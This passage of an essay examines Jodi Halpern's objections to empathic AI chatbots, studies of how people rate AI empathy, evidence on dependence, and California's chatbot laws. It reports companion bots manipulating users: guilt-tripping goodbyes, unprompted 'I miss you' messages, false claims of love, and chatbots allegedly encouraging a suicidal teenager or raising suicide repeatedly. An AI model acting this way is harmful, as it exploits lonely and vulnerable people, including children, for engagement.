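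A notice that says "you are talking to an AI" would only partly meet Halpern's objection, because users still wouldn't know whether "I care about you" means anything. A guest on a 2026 KQED programme said that a chatbot's behaviour and what people imagine behind the screen multiply each other's effect. Halpern goes further than a notice in her 2026 outline, where she wants to prohibit chatbots aimed at minors from misrepresenting their emotional capacities.

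### The case for empathic AI

*In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, sets aside whether AI can have empathy and examines how its expressions of empathy affect people. The four authors, who include the psychologist Paul Bloom, had disagreed about whether empathy is good at all, but they agree that people benefit from feeling understood and that AI could help more people feel that way.

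They point out that human empathy is unreliable. People tire of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers and favour their own group. In the authors' own informal tests, ChatGPT did none of these things. People also often tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person, and one study the authors cite found that confiding in a chatbot made people feel as good as confiding in a human.

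They answer Halpern's dilemma by arguing that people can feel cared for by something they know is a simulation, just as they become absorbed in a television character. Some users of the companion chatbot Replika know what it is and still have deep feelings for it. Therabot's users may be another example, since they rated their alliance with the app about as highly as patients rate theirs with a therapist.

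Like Halpern, Inzlicht and colleagues object to using empathic AI without telling people, which they call "dishonest and manipulative". They also worry that tireless empathy could make ordinary friends seem cold, that people might leave empathising to AI, and that unconditional support could encourage someone to treat others badly. They noticed that ChatGPT's replies included both a claim to resonate with their feelings and a disclaimer that it couldn't share feelings as humans do, and they wondered how much such disclaimers matter. They disagree with Halpern about adults who know they are talking to an AI and want to continue.

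Bloom goes further in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), where he imagines an 80-year-old woman with dementia whom nobody visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, however often she repeated herself, and he asks what could be better. He grants that chatbots aren't conscious and that their flattery may damage people, especially the young. But he would compare chatbots' harms with those of talking to therapists, mothers and best friends, which also sometimes goes badly. Montemayor and colleagues would answer that the woman deserves not to be fooled. That objection is weaker if nobody would visit her anyway, but stronger if her family uses the chatbot as an excuse to stay away.

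Another defence is that Halpern defines "empathy" too strictly. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, explain that in health care the word typically means understanding a patient's emotional experience, without sharing the feeling, and communicating that understanding. AI might well meet this definition, but the fuller account they cite also includes some emotional response, such as concern, and caring behaviour. The paper lists an AI company among its authors' affiliations.

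Halpern's definition of empathy, like the health care definition, doesn't require a doctor to share the patient's feelings, so the two are more similar than they seem. A chatbot can ask "Have I understood you correctly?", which is part of the health care definition and sounds like her empathic curiosity. But she would say the question has to come from someone who wants to know the answer.

### How people rate AI replies

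Researchers can test whether people value empathy less when it comes from a machine, though experiments can't settle what empathy is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* summarises a 2026 review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues. When people don't know who wrote the replies they are comparing, they often rate AI's as more empathic and supportive than those written by humans. In some studies, they preferred AI's replies to those from doctors, therapists and trained crisis responders. Ong's group calls this the "AI advantage". Ratings fall when people learn that a reply came from AI, which the group calls the "AI penalty".

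Inzlicht and colleagues describe an early example of the advantage, a study that used patients' questions from an internet forum. Health professionals judged ChatGPT's answers better than those of verified physicians and thought its bedside manner was better too, but they weren't the patients who had asked the questions. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* calls for research on patient outcomes, not just on whether replies sound empathic to raters.

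Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, co-wrote the 2024 letter with Halpern. Her research shows that many people prefer a human's reply to an AI's once they know who wrote each, even when the words are identical, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

The drop in ratings supports Halpern's side of the dilemma, since people value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them. One explanation is that human empathy takes time and effort, so it shows that someone chose to spend them on you. But a lower rating doesn't make a reply worthless, and someone who would rather hear from a friend may still be glad of a chatbot's answer when no friend is awake.

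The penalty may not last. Tagesson and Stenseke, replying to an article by Perry in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, suggest that doubts about another's empathy can come from attitude, whether or not the other can empathise. Inzlicht and colleagues cite evidence that people grow more open to AI after good experiences with it. If the penalty faded, Halpern would lose some evidence that people miss human empathy. But her clinical worry might grow, because users who stopped caring whether empathy was human could become attached more easily. These experiments can't test that worry, since a rating of one reply is little evidence about the effects of months of dependence.

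### What she concedes

Halpern accepts that chatbots can make some people feel better. "It will, and it has," she told Moe, adding that it was happening to people she was studying. She also accepts that some people find it easier to tell a bot something shameful. But she cautioned that different ways of feeling better have different long-term results. A socially anxious teenager might feel calmer every evening with a chatbot but find it no easier to speak to anyone at school.

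She told Moe that she would "never say never" about future systems, which is more cautious than the 2021 claim of impossibility. In her 2026 outline, she considers a more practical question: whether people would still become dependent on a chatbot and withdraw from others if it no longer served a business interest in addiction, looked less human and didn't claim to love anyone. She writes that she is "genuinely uncertain".

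She also asks whether restricting companion bots too much would be unjust to lonely teenagers who can't get care, many of whom call artificial empathy "better than nothing". She answers that the duty to prevent serious harm comes first, so companies would have to give up the incentive to foster addiction before such bots could be acceptable.

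## Dependence, crises and children: the harms she wants regulated

### Design for engagement

Halpern considers the rule about the timing of rewards the most important. On Depresh Mode, she compared social media to Las Vegas slot machines, which pay out at unpredictable moments. A gambler who knew that every tenth pull would pay could stop after a win, but one who can't predict the next win always has a reason to pull again. She said Instagram holds back "likes" and releases them in irregular bunches for the same effect, though she gave no source.

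Halpern doesn't want mental health and companion bots to use irregular rewards, because she thinks validation is already somewhat addictive. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives an example in *Companion chatbots* (2025), its analysis of the bill that became SB 243. Some bots send messages such as "I miss you" to users who have gone quiet. Users who might get such a message at any hour have a reason to keep checking their phones.

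Irregular rewards are only part of the problem. A ban on them wouldn't affect a chatbot that praises everything its user types, because it rewards the user every time.

Companion apps also use emotional tactics to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something left unsaid. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. One app, Flourish, used none of them, so they evidently aren't necessary to run a companion app. The experiments measured only single conversations, so they can't show that anyone became dependent.

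### How good is the evidence on dependence?

When California enacted SB 243, Halpern said there was solid evidence that social media addiction had significantly raised minors' suicide risk. She added that companion chatbots "appear to be equally or even more addictive" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*).

Her claim about social media has fairly good support. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths*, followed 4,285 American children for about four years. Those whose social media use became increasingly compulsive were roughly twice as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose use stayed low. Total screen time didn't predict it. But the study was observational, so children may have turned to their phones because they were already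 unhappy. It also didn't measure deaths.

The comparison with chatbots is much weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the average user of Character.AI, a companion platform, spends around two hours a day on it, comparable to TikTok. That figure comes from a statistics website, and Xiao's results suggest that hours of use are a poor measure of addiction. A fair test would ask users of both the same questions about compulsive use.

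For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. At the end, the heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and they socialised less. Supporters of tighter rules cite this result, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

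The effect of the assigned topics is harder to reconcile with Halpern's view, because she would expect confiding to be the greater danger. People told to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but they tended to be less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. However, the participants used a general chatbot because researchers had asked them to, and someone who seeks out a companion bot may respond differently.

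De Freitas and colleagues also found, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The benefit recurred over a week of daily use, and feeling heard helped explain it. But a week is too short to show whether users become dependent.

### When a user mentions suicide

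In 2024 Halpern told Moe that companion bots would say they cared and ask intimate questions about a user's depression. If the user then admitted to suicidal thoughts, which are common in depression, she said, the company would end the relationship and offer a helpline number. There was no "warm handoff", in which someone connects the patient directly with the next person who will help. Halpern compared this to a psychiatrist who wins a patient's trust and then tells him to leave the office and never speak to her again.

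Halpern said that finding out whether these cut-offs lead to more suicide attempts was a public health emergency. She also said she knew of no study on the question and hadn't checked the companies' practices for three or four months. The danger is plausible, but she had no evidence of how often the cut-offs led to harm.

The two deaths most prominent in California's debate involve allegations of the opposite failure. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had told a companion chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. His mother's lawsuit alleges that it encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office, which draws on court filings in *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children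 Advance in California Legislature*. A safe chatbot would have to stop a dangerous conversation without abandoning the person, ideally by bringing in a human.

### Free bots in schools

Halpern told Moe that some mental health companies give schools their bots for free, and schools have little money for counsellors or group activities. A socially anxious boy might spend lunch talking to a bot instead of joining a table. If this makes him feel better, he may do the same the next day, and he gets no practice at talking to other pupils. Halpern recalled a "Harvard Business Letter" that praised the giveaways as a brilliant long-term strategy because such children could become "customers for life".

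This is the opposite of the barista exercise, because the chatbot replaces the feared conversation instead of preparing him for it. That fits what therapists know about avoidance, but Halpern cited no study of pupils who had used these bots.

She cited a 2022 Harvard study for the claim that 61% of adolescents and young adults suffer from extreme loneliness. The figure appears to come from *Loneliness in America* (2021), a report by Harvard's Making Caring Common project. Its researchers surveyed about 950 Americans in October 2020, and 61% of those aged 18 to 25 reported serious loneliness. The survey didn't cover schoolchildren and took place in the first year of the pandemic, so it's poor evidence of how lonely pupils were in 2024.

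### Her three rules

When Moe asked what she would regulate, Halpern began with advertising. She said companies should not claim that a bot has empathy, cares about its users or loves them. One mental health firm's website had described its tool as "powered by empathy". Halpern told *The Washington Post* that it shouldn't, because the tool had no actual empathy, and the firm removed the phrase. She didn't name the firm to Moe, but the episode matches El País's account of Woebot. Public criticism was apparently enough to change the website, though the company could have done that without changing what the bot told users.

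Her second rule would ban irregular rewards in mental health and relationship bots. The third concerns schools, which she thinks should pay for human therapists instead of giving children empathy-based bots.

### What survived in SB 243

Halpern supported SB 243 from its introduction in January 2025. She said in a statement that we would never expose minors to other potentially harmful products "without safety testing and guardrails" (quoted in Symon, 2025, *Bill to Limit Youth Chatbot Usage Gains Support In The Senate*).

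The July 2025 draft included a version of the rule Halpern cared about most. Companies would have had to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". They would also have had to stop bots from encouraging people to use them more. This second requirement went further than Halpern's rule and might have covered constant flattery.

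The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains neither limit. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) shows only one set of amendments after July, on 4 September, so legislators must have removed the clause then. They also dropped independent audits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) states that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. The bill passed within a week, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

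| What Halpern asked for | July 2025 draft | SB 243 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advertising | Tell every user that the bot isn't human, at the start and every three hours | Tell users only if a reasonable person would be misled; tell known minors anyway, with reminders every three hours |
| No irregular rewards | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No such rule |
| No empathy-based bots in place of school therapists | A warning that companions may not suit some minors | The same warning |
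| Research on suicidal users | Yearly counts of users' suicidal thoughts and of how often the bot raised suicide | Yearly counts of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 |

Even the first row only partly meets her request, because a bot can say that it isn't human and still claim to love its user. The change to the reports also matters, because a count of referrals measures how often a notice appeared rather than how often a bot brought up suicide. Neither version would have tracked what happened to users afterwards.

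The signed law requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. In July, the Assembly committee's analysis described a protocol that would interrupt the conversation immediately, which sounds much like the cut-off Halpern feared. The final text doesn't mention interruption, but it doesn't require a warm handoff either, so a company may be able to comply by showing the sort of helpline number she considered inadequate.

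Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Halpern said she "could not be more relieved" that the bill had become law, and called it a first step. Her statement didn't mention the missing clause on rewards.

### Objections to the law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the reward clause on free speech grounds. It argued that courts would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling reason to restrict speech and must restrict as little as possible. It also argued that nobody had shown chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limits on all users, especially adults. That is a fair criticism of the broad July wording, because there is little evidence for Halpern's comparison with social media. A narrower ban on unprompted "I miss you" messages to children would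 be easier to defend.

The foundation also criticized parts that remained. It thought the required suicide protocol was too vague, and that the warning about minors wrongly implied every companion chatbot was risky for them.

TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies complained that the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad. They asked whether a chatbot that helps someone rehearse a job interview is meeting the user's "social needs". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that such a tool wouldn't typically replace a core relationship. By that reasoning, Halpern's barista exercise should fall outside the definition too. But the signed law has no specific exemption for mental health tools, so a CBT app that builds a relationship with its users might be covered.

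Gus Stevenson, who advises technology companies on young users, raised a more practical objection. He told Symon that children would click past age checks and reminders, and he preferred a permanent label in the chat window. A label would be harder to miss, but it wouldn't help a teenager who knows he's talking to a bot and is attached to it anyway.

### The 2026 bills

CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (2025) reported that child advocates had preferred a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). He promised a new children's bill for 2026 that would build on SB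 243.

On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. It requires companies to assess the risks to children, submit to independent child safety audits and verify ages (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). It also sets default limits on how long a child can chat. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI supported the law.

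The audits restore a protection that SB 243 had lost, and the alerts involve a person, though that person may not know what to do. The time limits are less promising if compulsive use matters more than hours of use. Another law signed that day, AB 1709, is closer to Halpern's thinking about addictive design, but it applies to social media platforms, which must either remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off.

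Two bills by Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, did not become law. One of them, SB 300, would have required companies to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, whereas SB 243 requires only reasonable measures. Industry groups said a single failure could make a careful company liable. The bill passed the Senate 38–0 but went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). It contained none of Halpern's three rules.

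Padilla's SB 903 came closer to her position. It would have banned offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots and required a licensed professional to review any therapeutic decision made with AI. The Senate passed it unanimously and the Assembly passed it with one vote against, but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

It isn't clear whether Halpern had any role in the 2026 bills. Padilla's office quoted her in support of SB 243, but didn't quote her in its spring announcement about SB 1119. The published list of positions on SB 300 includes only organisations.

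### People who can't get a therapist

Many people use chatbots because they can't get human care. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Kristen Johansson turned to ChatGPT after the price of her therapy sessions rose from $30 to $275, enough to pay for more than 13 months of ChatGPT.

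In reply, Halpern told Moe she worries that health systems will use bots as a cheaper substitute and leave patients with even less human help. A school that gets a free bot, for example, might put off hiring a counsellor, and the next year, with the bot already there, a counsellor might look like an extra expense.

This is a good argument against letting a school or an insurer count a chatbot as a replacement for a therapist. But it's a prediction, since Halpern gave Moe no figures showing that bots had reduced human services. It is also a poor answer to Johansson, who lost her $30 sessions with a therapist because of insurance and wouldn't get them back if ChatGPT were taken away.

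Halpern could answer that insurers will feel less pressure to pay for therapy if enough people settle for a $20 app. That may be true, but Johansson would be giving up something that helps her now for a political benefit she might never see. The alternatives Halpern accepts don't help her much. A CBT tool is supposed to be used in coordination with a therapist, and Johansson can't afford one. She could use a smart journal on her own, but it isn't meant to comfort her after a bad dream.

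Halpern's rule on irregular rewards would help someone like Johansson more, because it would let her keep the chatbot while limiting one way a company could make her dependent on it. California dropped that rule, and the stronger protections it has since enacted apply only to children.
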